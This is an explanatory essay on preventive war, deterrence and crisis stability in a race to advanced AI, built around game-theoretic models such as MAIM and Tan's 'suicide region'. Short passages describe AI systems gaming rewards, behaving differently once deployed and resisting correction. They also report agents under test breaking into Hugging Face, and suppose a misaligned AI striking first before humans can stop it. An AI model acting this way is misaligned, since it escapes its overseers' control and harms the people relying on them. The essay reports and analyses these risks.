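# Preemption and Deterrence in Races to Dangerous AI Capabilities

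## The terms of deterrence and what is feared in advanced AI

In a race to a dangerous capability, governments or companies compete to be first to build something that would give its owner great power over the rest. The best-known case is the race for nuclear weapons. A growing number of strategists see the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as another, with the United States and China in the lead. A competitor may become less safe as it gets closer to the goal, because the capability protects nobody until it works, and rivals who expect to be at its owner's mercy afterwards have a reason to attack before then. A leader that expects an attack may slow down or bargain, or it may hurry and hide its work, hoping to finish before anyone acts.

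Strategists discuss these choices in a vocabulary that dates largely from the Cold War, and writers on AI have borrowed it, sometimes loosely.

### Attack, deterrence and stability

In a preventive attack, one side strikes a rival that is not about to attack, to stop it from becoming dangerous later. American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China had tested a bomb (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy*). In a preemptive attack, one side strikes because it believes the other is about to strike. According to Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, Soviet war planning in the 1960s rested entirely on preemption, partly because Soviet planners were convinced that the Americans intended to preempt them.

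Deterrence means discouraging an act that the other side has not yet taken. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm after the act, such as severe economic sanctions on a country that invades its neighbour. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed, for example by stationing enough troops on the border to defeat the invasion. Mazarr (2021) notes in *Understanding Deterrence* that most classic studies find denial more reliable. Troops in the invader's path clearly show commitment, whereas an aggressor may persuade itself that the defender will not carry out a punishment that could widen the war.

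In an AI race, a government may want to deter a rival from bidding for dominance, and the rival may want to deter an attack on its project. The proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) concerns the first of these. In it, Hendrycks and colleagues claim that threats of sabotage will discourage any state from bidding for dominance.

Compellence is the use of threats to make the other side do something, usually to give up what it already has. Mallory's *New Challenges in Cross-Domain Deterrence* treats it as a form of coercion distinct from deterrence. The American demand in 1962 that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba was compellence. Warning a developer not to begin training a new AI system would be deterrence. Demanding that it shut down training already under way would be compellence, since the developer would have to abandon work it had paid for.

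Crisis stability exists when neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. The economist Thomas Schelling described in 1960 how the fear that an opponent will strike first can itself push a government to strike. Forces that are easy to destroy on the ground make this worse. Acton gives the example of August 1978, when two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American east coast and the United States raised the alert at five air bases, then dispersed aircraft from them. Dispersal protected the planes, but a nervous opponent can read such a step as preparation for an attack.

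Arms-race stability is the counterpart of crisis stability over months and years. It exists when neither side has an incentive to enlarge or improve its forces out of fear that the other will strike first. Kurita's *Revisiting Strategic Stability* defines it slightly more broadly, as a state in which neither side has any incentive to expand its nuclear arms. In early 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that American planners had examined a first strike during the Berlin crisis the previous summer. This seems to have contributed to his decision to put missiles in Cuba and to a build-up of long-range forces. Acton regards crisis instability and arms-race instability as the same reaction to vulnerability, differing only in whether states have minutes or years to act.

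A state has a secure second strike if it can retaliate devastatingly after an attack. Missile submarines hidden at sea are the standard example. When both sides have such forces, an attacker gains little by going first. An AI project still in development gives its owner no equivalent, because the owner cannot use a wrecked data centre to retaliate and would have to rely on its other forces.

### Why most attacks on AI projects would be preventive

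Writers on AI often say "preemptive" where these definitions call for "preventive". Hendrycks and colleagues describe MAIM as "preventive sabotage", but they also warn that a government compound for building superintelligence would be open to "preemptive attack". The danger in both cases is what the project's owner might do with a finished system, or what the system might do if its owner could not control it. The owner is not about to strike anyone, so "preventive" fits both. Burdette and Demelash keep to "preventive" in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

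Calling an attack on a data centre preemptive rather than preventive makes the case for it appear stronger, because the word implies a response to an imminent attack. A preemptive attacker believes that war is coming within hours or days and wants to strike first. A preventive attacker starts a conflict now to avoid a future that may never arrive, and so must predict the rival's future capabilities and intentions. The Royal Australian Air Force's definitions likewise tie preemption to clearly imminent danger rather than speculation.

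An urgent attack is not necessarily preemptive. A government might believe it had only weeks left in which sabotage could work, but the attack would still be preventive if the rival had no plan to strike. It would be preemptive if, for example, the government believed that the rival had a working system and was about to use it against the government's nuclear forces. Sabotage could also lead the victim to strike preemptively, if it took the first cyberattack as the start of a general war.

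### What the competitors are trying to build

Frontier developers are the companies and state projects that train the most capable AI models. Their main physical input is compute, the chips and computing capacity used to train and run those models. Compute sits in buildings that draw large amounts of power, so a rival can look for it and attack it, or try to cut off the supply of chips. Training produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with access to the weights can copy them like any other file. Destroying a data centre does not destroy a model if its owner keeps a copy elsewhere, and a thief can take the weights without entering the building.

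Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, but definitions differ on how capable it must be and at how many tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require it to perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), imposed no definition on its contributors, but reports that most had in mind human-level performance, a general scope and some autonomy. If a government threatened to attack any project "approaching AGI", its rivals could interpret that threshold differently, and a few writers believe that AGI already exists.

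Superintelligence is AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Those who fear a rival getting it usually fear that it would bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power for one actor to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "strategic monopoly" and distinguish it from a lesser condition, "subnuclear dominance". An AI-enabled cyberweapon that could suddenly disable a country's infrastructure might bring only subnuclear dominance, because the victim would still have its nuclear weapons. A strategic monopoly would also require a way to counter those weapons, perhaps by locating every missile submarine or building a near-perfect missile defence. Whether any AI could make this possible is disputed. The political scientist James Fearon argues in the same collection of essays that it could not against a well-prepared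 nuclear power.

### Domination and loss of control

A rival's success in building superintelligence might be intolerable to other governments. Hendrycks and colleagues think superintelligence would speed up all later military innovation, so its sole owner would pull ahead in many kinds of weapon at once. Other governments would then depend on the owner's restraint for their survival. Even an owner with no aggressive plans would have trouble reassuring them, because its intentions could change after they had lost the means to resist.

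The project might also be intolerable because its owner loses control of the AI. Rendall and colleagues explain how this could happen without any malice on the AI's part. Developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour that stands in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. A system may also behave well in training but differently in use. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so a very capable system with the wrong goal could resist correction. As evidence that AI systems already break rules in pursuit of reward, Rendall and colleagues cite the investigations of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents, during a test, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

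Researchers disagree about how likely the worst outcome is. Hendrycks and colleagues consider loss of control "highly likely and the default" if people start fully automated AI research at full speed with present safeguards. Rendall and colleagues treat the probability as uncertain, though they report a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. Such a survey measures expert worry, and a government cannot use it to determine whether a particular rival's project is about to fail.

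News about safety affects the two fears differently. If a developer finds a dependable way to control its most capable systems, anyone worried about runaway AI should be relieved, but a rival worried about domination has more to fear because the developer can make better use of what it builds. Evidence of poor control has the opposite effect. Improving safety is therefore not enough to reassure a hostile government; the developer would also have to show that it will not use the system to dominate.

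Competitors share an interest in avoiding loss of control, since the owner and its population would be among the victims, but under pressure they may still risk it. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They worry that officials in an AI race might accept a risk above 10 per cent if they thought the alternative was defeat.

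### Automated research and the value of a small lead

Much of the fear of sudden domination rests on the possibility that AI will take over AI research. Developers already use AI to help write code and run experiments. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence recursion" for a population of AI systems designing the next generation without human researchers. They imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Multiplying these figures gives the equivalent of a million researchers, but output would not grow in proportion, because experiments compete for the same chips and some have to wait for the results of others. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore use a much smaller figure, a tenfold overall speed-up, which would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

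A tenfold speed-up can turn a six-month lead into a gap of five years' work at the old pace. Suppose two developers are six months apart, and each gets the speed-up on reaching the same level of capability. The leader makes five years' progress at the old pace during the six months when only it has the speed-up. In general, a lead of *L* years becomes a gap of *s* × *L* years of old-pace progress, where *s* is the speed-up. If the follower then advances at the new rate as well, the gap stops growing but does not close. If the rate keeps rising as each generation of AI designs a better one, a process known as an "intelligence explosion", the gap widens further.

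Under these assumptions, waiting becomes more dangerous for a rival. A change in relative power that would once have taken years, leaving the rival time to build up or negotiate, could happen at closer to the pace of a crisis.

Each assumption is open to challenge. The speed-up might level off quickly. Rendall and colleagues cite the point, made by sceptics of rapid change, that ideas must still go through procurement and production before they become weapons or economic output. They also note the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived, because a follower who steals the leader's weights or methods skips part of the five years.

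As of October 2026 there is limited evidence that research is accelerating in this way. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages are arguably visible in the crucial role of AI coding agents in AI engineering. AI help with engineering still falls short of a recursion, and in 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues likewise distinguished the AI-assisted research of the time from fully autonomous research. Expert opinion leans towards acceleration later on. In the 2023 survey, more than half of the researchers gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The survey's forecast was a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and many experts now expect AGI within a decade. These forecasts are hard to check because, according to Rendall and colleagues, current assessments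 of AI capabilities are imprecise and frequently off target.

Rival governments can draw opposite conclusions from a record like this. In the 2025 collection, Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of ambiguity before AGI is the main danger, because governments will misjudge one another's capabilities. She argues that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed is the problem, since competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety. A third contributor, Karl Mueller, observes that stability depends on what decision-makers believe, so fear of a breakthrough could prompt a preventive attack even if the breakthrough were technically impossible. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely but leave the risk of losing control unaddressed.

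## Why an expected shift in power can lead to attack

War takes lives, money and property from both sides, so two governments that can roughly foresee how a war would end should be able to find terms that leave both better off than fighting. Political scientists who study war as bargaining have proposed reasons why governments sometimes fail to agree on such terms. One closely fits the race for advanced AI: a government may attack because its rival is about to become much stronger and cannot bind itself to use the new strength with restraint.

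### Why a bargain should exist, and why it can fail

The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a strong country with an 80 per cent chance of winning a war against a weak one over territory worth 100. The war would cost each country 10. On average, fighting would leave the strong country with 70 (80 minus its costs) and the weak country with 10 (20 minus its costs). Both would do better with any peaceful division that gives the strong country between 70 and 90. That range is 20 wide because the war would cost the two countries 20 in total.

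*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) identifies two main reasons why rational governments might fight. One is private information. Governments know more than their rivals do about their own strength and resolve, and they have reason to exaggerate both, so a government that suspects a bluff may offer too little to prevent war. The other is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because a party that will be stronger later cannot bind itself to keep the bargain. The paper also considers disputes over indivisible things, but finds them less convincing as a cause of war. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that these disputes are commitment problems too. The two sides could avoid war by, for instance, drawing lots for the prize at odds that match their military strength, but the loser might refuse to hand it over.

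Powell also thinks that scholars have relied too much on private information to explain war. If ignorance were the only obstacle, a government that knew what its rival would accept would always make that concession, however large, rather than fight, because a deal saves what the war would destroy. But in 1939 the British government became more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler's aims. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East. Better intelligence about a rival's AI project might also make an attack more likely, if it confirmed that the project was real and nearly finished.

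The commitment problem can lead to war even when neither side is mistaken or aggressive. As Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, the rising state would like to guarantee that it will not exploit the declining state later, and the declining state would like to accept. Both know that the guarantee will be worthless once the rising state is dominant, because no court or police force can enforce it. The rising state can offer compensation in advance, but only from what it has today. If the declining state expects to lose more than that later, it may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

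Fearon attributes preventive war to states' inability to commit to a bargain, not to a rival's growth alone. Powell adds that the shift in power must be large and rapid. He finds the same mechanism behind preemptive attacks, where a side that waits loses the benefit of striking first, and behind disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Disputes over limits on AI development could belong to this last group. A government that agreed to stop training its most capable systems would give up both those systems and some of its ability to resist the next demand.

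### A worked example

A simple model shows how large and rapid a shift must be to lead to attack. Two states share something of value, such as territory or influence, in every period from now on. Its total value over all periods is 1. The declining state would win it all with probability *p* if it fought now, and with probability *p′* if it fought after the shift. By fighting, it would permanently lose a share *c* of the total. The present period has weight 1 − *d*, and all later periods together have weight *d*.

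If the declining state attacks now, it can expect *p* − *c*. If it does not, the most its rival can do is concede everything in the present period, which is worth 1 − *d*. After the shift the rival will concede only what force requires. That is *p′* − *c*, the amount the declining state could expect from a later war, or nothing if a later war would cost more than it could win. Attack therefore pays when

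*p* − *c* > (1 − *d*) + *d* × max(0, *p′* − *c*)

where max(0, *p′* − *c*) means whichever is larger, zero or *p′* − *c*. The table gives three cases, all with *p* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.9.

| Case | *p′* | *c* | Value of attacking now | Most that peace can offer | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep fall in power | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Slight fall in power | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.505 | No |
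| Steep fall, costlier war | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.1 | No |

When the declining state's chance of winning is about to drop from 0.6 to 0.1, it gets nothing after the shift, because it would lose as much from fighting a later war as it could expect to gain. Even if its rival conceded everything today, it would get only 0.1, so it does better by attacking. If its chance is about to drop only to 0.55, peace is slightly better than war. War becomes the better choice if the chance will fall below about 0.544, so an expected loss of less than six percentage points is enough to cause a war in this example. This very low threshold comes from assuming that the loss is permanent and that the declining state cares a great deal about the future.

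The slight fall in the table could also be the first step of a long decline. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning drops from 0.6 to 0.1 in ten steps of 0.05, one per period. It ends up just as weak as in the first case, but it is never better off attacking, because in each period the rival can compensate it for the small loss to come. The same total loss leads to war if it happens all at once, as it might if AI took over AI research.

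Even if the decline is gradual, the rising state would have to hand over 95 per cent of what is in dispute to keep the peace in the first period, even though its chance of winning a war is already 40 per cent and growing. A real government would find that hard to defend at home. It is also unclear what a state leading in AI could hand over on that scale, unless it shared the technology itself.

If the declining state expects large enough losses from war, it won't attack even when its fall is steep. With *p′* at 0.1, attacking is no longer worthwhile once *c*, the state's loss from war, reaches 0.5, or half the value of everything at stake. Nuclear retaliation could easily cause greater losses than that. The state would then accept its decline, although it would get a very poor bargain afterwards.

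### What the model leaves out

In the model, a war settles the dispute permanently, but an attack on an AI project might only delay the project. The owner could rebuild, perhaps in a better-protected place, and the attacker would face the same choice again with a more hostile rival. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2007) makes a related objection, arguing that the standard theory does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem, since a rising state that survives the war may still be unable to make a believable promise. The paper instead models war as a series of battles with chances to settle along the way. For a government considering sabotage, *p* should therefore reflect the chance of stopping the rival's project for long enough to matter, which may be much lower than the chance of damaging a building.

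The shift in power in the model also happens regardless of what anyone does, as when one economy grows faster than another, but building an advanced AI system is a choice. The rising state might respond to the prospect of attack by stopping, hiding its work or speeding up, and the inequality leaves this out because it covers only the declining state's decision.

Divisions within a government can also lead to war. Powell describes a case in which domestic factions that cannot commit to a division of power among themselves end up fighting a foreign state, although there would be no war if each state acted as one. He also describes a route to war that requires no sudden shift in power. A state may fight because permanently maintaining the forces needed to deter an attack would cost more than trying once to remove the threat. A country living beside a superintelligent rival might face this problem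 every year if each advance in the rival's AI required more defence spending.

The model leaves out dangers that both sides share, such as losing control of an AI. That risk reduces what the rising state gains by finishing first and may give it its own reasons to stop. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a game-theoretic analysis of the race to cumulative risks such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. A shared danger could also strengthen the case for attack, because no promise about a rival's intentions would reassure a government that thought the rival was about to lose control of an AI.

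### Why a government may wait until the last moment

Even if an expected shift in power makes attack worthwhile, a government has reason to wait while the rival's project is small, because the project may fail and the government would then have fought for nothing. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models two states, one of which can invest in nuclear weapons while the other observes its progress imperfectly. Unless they agree on a nonproliferation deal, the observing state attacks only when the programme's success seems imminent.

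Suppose the declining state in the worked example again has *p* = 0.6, *c* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.9, but is not sure that the shift will come. The rival may succeed in the next period, which would cut *p* to 0.1. If it does not, nothing changes and the declining state can still attack later. If the chance of success is 5 per cent, waiting can be worth up to 0.5275, more than the 0.5 the state expects from attacking now. If the chance is 20 per cent, waiting is worth at most 0.46, so attacking is better. Attacking becomes the better choice once the chance exceeds about 11 per cent. A government can therefore tolerate a project for years while each year's chance of a breakthrough is small, then decide to attack when the chance rises, even though its goals and its view of the rival have not changed.

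In Bas and Coe's model, waiting is risky because chance decides when the programme makes progress and when the other state finds out. The other state may not notice before the programme succeeds, or it may overestimate the programme's progress and start what Bas and Coe call a "mistaken" preventive war. Such errors are at least as likely with AI, where progress is harder to observe than the construction of a reactor. If AI research accelerated sharply near the end, the period in which success was imminent might last only weeks. A government that planned to wait for clear evidence could miss that period, and one that knew this might attack on weaker evidence.

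Bas and Coe prove that, in their model, war does not occur after the rival has the weapon. In every later period the two states reach a bargain in which the older power keeps a share equal to its reduced chance of winning plus the damage a war would do to its rival. The older power gets less than before, but it no longer has a shift in power to prevent, so the danger of war is greatest just before the rival succeeds. The proof assumes that the balance of power does not change again. This is reasonable when a state has just acquired nuclear weapons, but less reasonable for AI, because a state with AGI may expect to keep improving it, and the other state would then face one shift after another.

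### Four variables that affect the danger

Burdette and Demelash, who work at the American research organisation RAND, apply this kind of reasoning directly to AGI. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes their four variables:

- the characteristics of the expected shift in power;
- the effectiveness of different preventive strategies;
- the costs of those strategies; and
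- how inevitable conflict with the rival appears.

In the worked example, the expected shift is the gap between *p* and *p′*, but how fast the gap opens and how long it lasts also matter. A government that thinks it can catch up within a few years has less reason to attack than one that expects to fall permanently behind. According to Burdette and Demelash, attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets there first. Clark points out that the risk falls if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because governments will then feel they have time to respond.

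A blockade, a cyberattack and a bombing raid differ in how likely they are to stop a project and how likely they are to start a wider war, so a government may reject war and still consider sabotage. In the worked example, a form of attack with a smaller *c* may also have a smaller *p*, so the inequality may or may not hold.

The inevitability of conflict covers both armed conflict and the chance that the rival will make excessive demands once it is stronger. The worked example assumes that the rising state takes everything it can, but in practice a government has to estimate how likely that is. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) includes a model of this decision. Let *h* be the chance that a rival with a decisive strategic advantage turns aggressive, *K* the harm the government would suffer from a preventive conflict, and *V* the harm it would suffer if the rival used its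 advantage to threaten the country's survival. The government refrains from attack only if *h* is no greater than *K*/*V*. If *V* is ten times *K*, a chance of aggression above 10 per cent is enough to justify attack, but if *V* is only twice *K*, the chance must exceed 50 per cent.

That calculation assumes that the rival is certain to get the advantage if nobody attacks, and that an attack would prevent it. Patell and Guest stress that real governments would be unsure whether such an advantage is possible and whether the rival is on course to get it. If a government thinks there is a one-in-five chance that both are true, and domination is ten times as bad as conflict, attack is worthwhile only when the chance of aggression exceeds 50 per cent, rather than 10 per cent. A rival that wants to avoid attack may therefore only need to lower the other side's estimate of that chance below such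 a threshold, rather than make a perfect promise of restraint.

Drawing on past shifts in power and on nuclear proliferation, RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* concludes that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks. Clark concludes that if the danger of attack depends on leaders believing in very powerful AI, experts who explain its potential to governments may be making an attack more likely, although keeping leaders ignorant has obvious dangers too.

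### How likely is a preventive war?

Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios for preventive military action and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. A passage Clark quotes from them suggests why. They write that leaders might go to war if they believed that AGI would shift power decisively and irrevocably, that the shift would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, that force could prevent the shift, and that they could avoid a general war that might destroy them anyway. A government would have to hold all four beliefs at once. If each belief were as likely as not, and independent of the others, a government would hold all four only one time in sixteen.

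The beliefs that could lead to an attack are unlikely to be independent. A leader who believes that superintelligence is close may also be more inclined to think that its owner will dominate, and fear can make a risky attack look more promising than it is. The low probability of attack in Burdette and Demelash's May 2025 working paper is a judgement about scenarios, not a frequency based on similar events, since no state has yet attacked a rival's AGI project. That judgement could become out of date if leaders come to take AGI more seriously.

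Other writers think the danger is greater. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that private information and, above all, commitment problems create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of the range of estimates and an article by Burdette and three coauthors at the low end. Much of this disagreement is about what AI will be able to do. Someone who thinks no state could gain a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power will see little reason for a rational leader to start a war over AGI.

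### Is a state likelier to attack to keep a monopoly than to prevent one?

Burdette and Demelash also conclude that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. A later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for "preventive attacks", a broader category that can include strikes short of war. This is surprising because the state facing a rival's monopoly would seem to have the most to fear.

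The size of the expected shift does not explain why a state with a monopoly on AGI would attack and a state without AGI would not. Suppose the monopolist would win a war with probability 0.9 now and 0.5 once its rival catches up, while the state without AGI would win with probability 0.5 now and 0.1 once its rival has a monopoly. Each state's chance of winning would fall by 0.4. If the future has a weight of 0.9 and war lowers a state's payoff by 0.1, both attack. The monopolist gets 0.8 from attacking and 0.46 from not attacking, and the state without AGI gets 0.4 and 0.1.

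The difference appears when war is more damaging. If war lowers either side's payoff by 0.45, the monopolist still attacks, because it would get 0.45 from war and at most 0.145 from peace. The state without AGI does not attack, because it would get only 0.05 from war and 0.1 from peace. Because the monopolist is more likely to win, it will accept losses that would deter a weaker state. But if war would lower either side's payoff by 0.85, as it might if both had large nuclear forces that would survive an attack, the monopolist would not attack either. The asymmetry therefore depends partly on whether AGI makes its owner stronger in war or able to limit the damage from retaliation.

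The monopolist would also know more than a state trying to prevent the monopoly. It would have a working system and could see what AGI had done for its own economy and armed forces, while the other state would have to act on a forecast it may not believe. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that influential people in China appear more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models will scale to superintelligence. The paper also predicts that China will watch American AI development closely and competently, so this scepticism could fade as evidence accumulates. Fear of a coming monopoly might then peak late, when little time was left to act.

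According to *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012), when only one side has a new military technology, war is more likely if the shift in power caused by its spread would be large, likely and durable. When neither side has it, war is more likely if the expected shift is asymmetric, for example because one side has a better chance of getting the technology. In a close race, each government may think it is about as likely to gain as to lose, which gives it less reason to start a war. This no longer holds once one competitor is clearly ahead.

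A durable first-mover advantage gives a rival more reason to use force to prevent an AGI monopoly, but gives the monopolist less reason to use force to preserve it. If the first state to build AGI stays far ahead even after its rival builds one too, it loses little when its monopoly ends. The monopolist's motive is strongest when AGI gives a state a large advantage that shrinks greatly once a rival has AGI too. A monopolist might also be able to stay ahead without attacking, for example by outgrowing its rival or restricting the rival's supply of chips. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly, which ended in 1949.

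If Burdette and Demelash are right about the asymmetry, it is a problem for MAIM, which relies on states that are behind to threaten the state that is ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that they propose sabotage, which might cost the attacker far less than war. At a cost of 0.1 in the example above, the state without AGI does attack, provided sabotage is as likely as war to stop its rival and does not lead to war.

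## How the fear of moving second makes a crisis unstable

A government that has no wish to harm a rival may still attack it for fear of moving second, and the rival may be reasoning the same way. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. He gave the example of a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both men would be happy for the burglar to leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

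Two governments of equal and unchanging strength can face this danger if their forces are easy to destroy. Unlike the commitment problem, it does not require a shift in power.

### A worked crisis

Suppose two governments must each decide whether to strike or wait, without knowing what the other will do. If both wait, neither loses anything. A government that strikes while its rival waits loses 20, because some of the rival's forces survive and retaliate. A government that waits while its rival strikes loses 100. If both strike, each loses 60. Both do best if neither strikes, so neither would strike if it were sure the other would wait.

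Let *q* be the chance that the rival strikes. Striking then costs 20 + 40*q* on average, and waiting costs 100*q*. Striking is cheaper once *q* exceeds one third. More generally, let *F* be the loss from striking first, *W* the loss from waiting while the rival strikes, and *B* the loss if both strike. Striking pays when

*q* > *F* / (*F* + *W* − *B*)

The difference *W* − *B* is what a government saves by striking if its rival strikes too.

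| Forces on both sides | *F* | *W* | *B* | Striking pays if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 20 | 100 | 60 | 33% |
| Partly protected | 40 | 80 | 65 | 73% |
| Secure | 60 | 65 | 65 | 100% |

When forces are secure, a government that waits through an attack ends up no worse off than if it had struck at the same moment. Expecting an attack therefore gives it no reason to strike at any probability of attack below 1.

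Protecting one side's forces can make both sides less likely to strike first. Suppose only one government hides its missiles at sea. It still loses 20 if it strikes first and 60 if both strike, but it now loses 65 if it waits and is attacked. The threshold probability of attack above which it does better to strike rises from 33 to 80 per cent. Its rival still loses 100 if it waits and is attacked, but it now loses 60 if it strikes first and perhaps 65 if both strike, so its threshold rises to 63 per cent. A government can therefore have an interest in keeping its opponent's weapons safe.

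When forces are vulnerable, a small doubt can be enough to start a war. Suppose each government sees a 20 per cent chance that its rival has already decided to attack, and another 20 per cent chance that its rival is nervous and will strike if it puts the chance of being attacked above 15 per cent. Otherwise the rival is an ordinary government, which will strike only if it puts that chance above one third. A nervous government sees at least a 20 per cent chance of attack, so it strikes. That raises the total chance to 40 per cent, so an ordinary government strikes too, and war is certain. If the chance that the rival had already decided to attack were only 10 per cent, nervous and ordinary governments could both wait.

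Rendall and colleagues point out that the fear that an AI could disarm a nuclear power could make states quicker to fire, even if no AI could do this. They also expect military AI to shorten the time for decisions, which would leave a nervous government less chance to discover that it was wrong. They suggest that a similar standoff could arise between people and a misaligned AI. People could stop such a system only before it became superintelligent, and the system might foresee the attempt, so both could have reason to act first even if both preferred to cooperate.

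### Attacking a project and deploying a system early

A government in an AI race can move first by attacking its rival's project or by deploying its own system before it knows the system is safe. Economists call early deployment "preemption" because it forestalls a competitor, even though it involves no attack.

Schelling's model fits an attack on an AI project less well than it fits an attack on missiles. A missile destroyed in its silo cannot be used to retaliate, but a government that loses a data centre keeps its other forces and can attack the aggressor's data centres the following week. Suppose a government loses 50 if its project is destroyed, and either side can always retaliate in kind. Each side then loses 50 whether it strikes first, second or at the same moment as its rival, so *F*, *W* and *B* all equal 50 and the threshold is 100 per cent, as it is with secure nuclear forces.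 A government might still attack to delay its rival, but that attack would be preventive rather than preemptive.

Each side again fears moving second if the first attack also removes the victim's ability to retaliate. This could happen if hidden access to a rival's network is likely to disappear once a crisis begins, or if the attacker's undamaged AI soon becomes good enough to block sabotage.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat behind MAIM is not credible because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. If so, neither has much to gain from sabotaging first or much to fear from waiting. A nuclear attack on a project, however, would recreate Schelling's original problem. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity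 that looks harmless, but they think either might take the risk if the rival's AI were evidently going through an intelligence explosion.

Early deployment leaves the rival's project and weapons intact. The second mover loses because the first has taken the prize, and if the system gets out of control, both suffer.

### The "suicide region"

In economic theory, it is generally better to delay an irreversible investment when its outcome is very uncertain. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, asks why the United States and China are nonetheless speeding up AI development while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe. Tan argues that neither competitor has a reason to wait, because everyone would share the catastrophe.

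For comparison with the AI race, the paper works out when a nuclear power would strike first. Let *V* be the value of victory, *I* the cost of acting, *D* the damage from a failed first strike, and *π* the chance that the strike disarms the rival. Waiting preserves the peace and is worth 0. A first strike pays only if *V* exceeds

*V\** = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

With *I* = 1 and *D* = 100, the threshold *V\** is 12.2 if a strike has a 90 per cent chance of disarming the rival, and 910 if the chance is 10 per cent. Greater damage (*D*) raises the threshold, so the prospect of a terrible war restrains both sides.

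In the AI race, *π* is the chance that a deployed system is safe, and *D* is the damage to each side if it is not. If the first state to deploy takes the whole prize, *V*, it can expect *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*. The state that waits wins nothing and can expect −(1 − *π*)*D*, because the catastrophe is global. The *D* term is the same in both amounts, so it cancels when a state compares them. Deploying first is therefore better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/*π*, however large *D* is. That threshold is 1.1 at *π* = 0.9 and 10 at *π* = 0.1.

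However, deployment is worth more than 0 only when *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*, the same formula as in the nuclear case. Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the suicide region. With *π* = 0.9, it runs from 1.1 to 12.2. If *V* is 5, deploying is worth −6.5 and letting the rival deploy is worth −10, so each state rushes to deploy, although both would get 0 if neither did. A larger *D* widens the region because it raises only the upper threshold.

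This result depends on what a state expects to happen if it waits. Tan assumes that the rival in the AI race will deploy, with the same chance of failure, but that the rival in the nuclear standoff will do nothing. Much of the contrast between nuclear weapons and AI comes from this difference. But a nuclear state with vulnerable forces, like those in the first row of the table, cannot count on peace if it waits either.

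A small change to the model shows how much the assumption matters. Let *r* be the chance that the rival deploys if the first state waits, and suppose that otherwise nobody deploys. The threshold becomes

*V\** = (*I* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

| Chance that the rival deploys (*r*) | *V\** if *D* = 100 | *V\** if *D* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 12.2 |
| 50% | 6.7 | 56.7 |
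| 0% | 12.2 | 112.2 |

*(I = 1 and π = 0.9 throughout.)*

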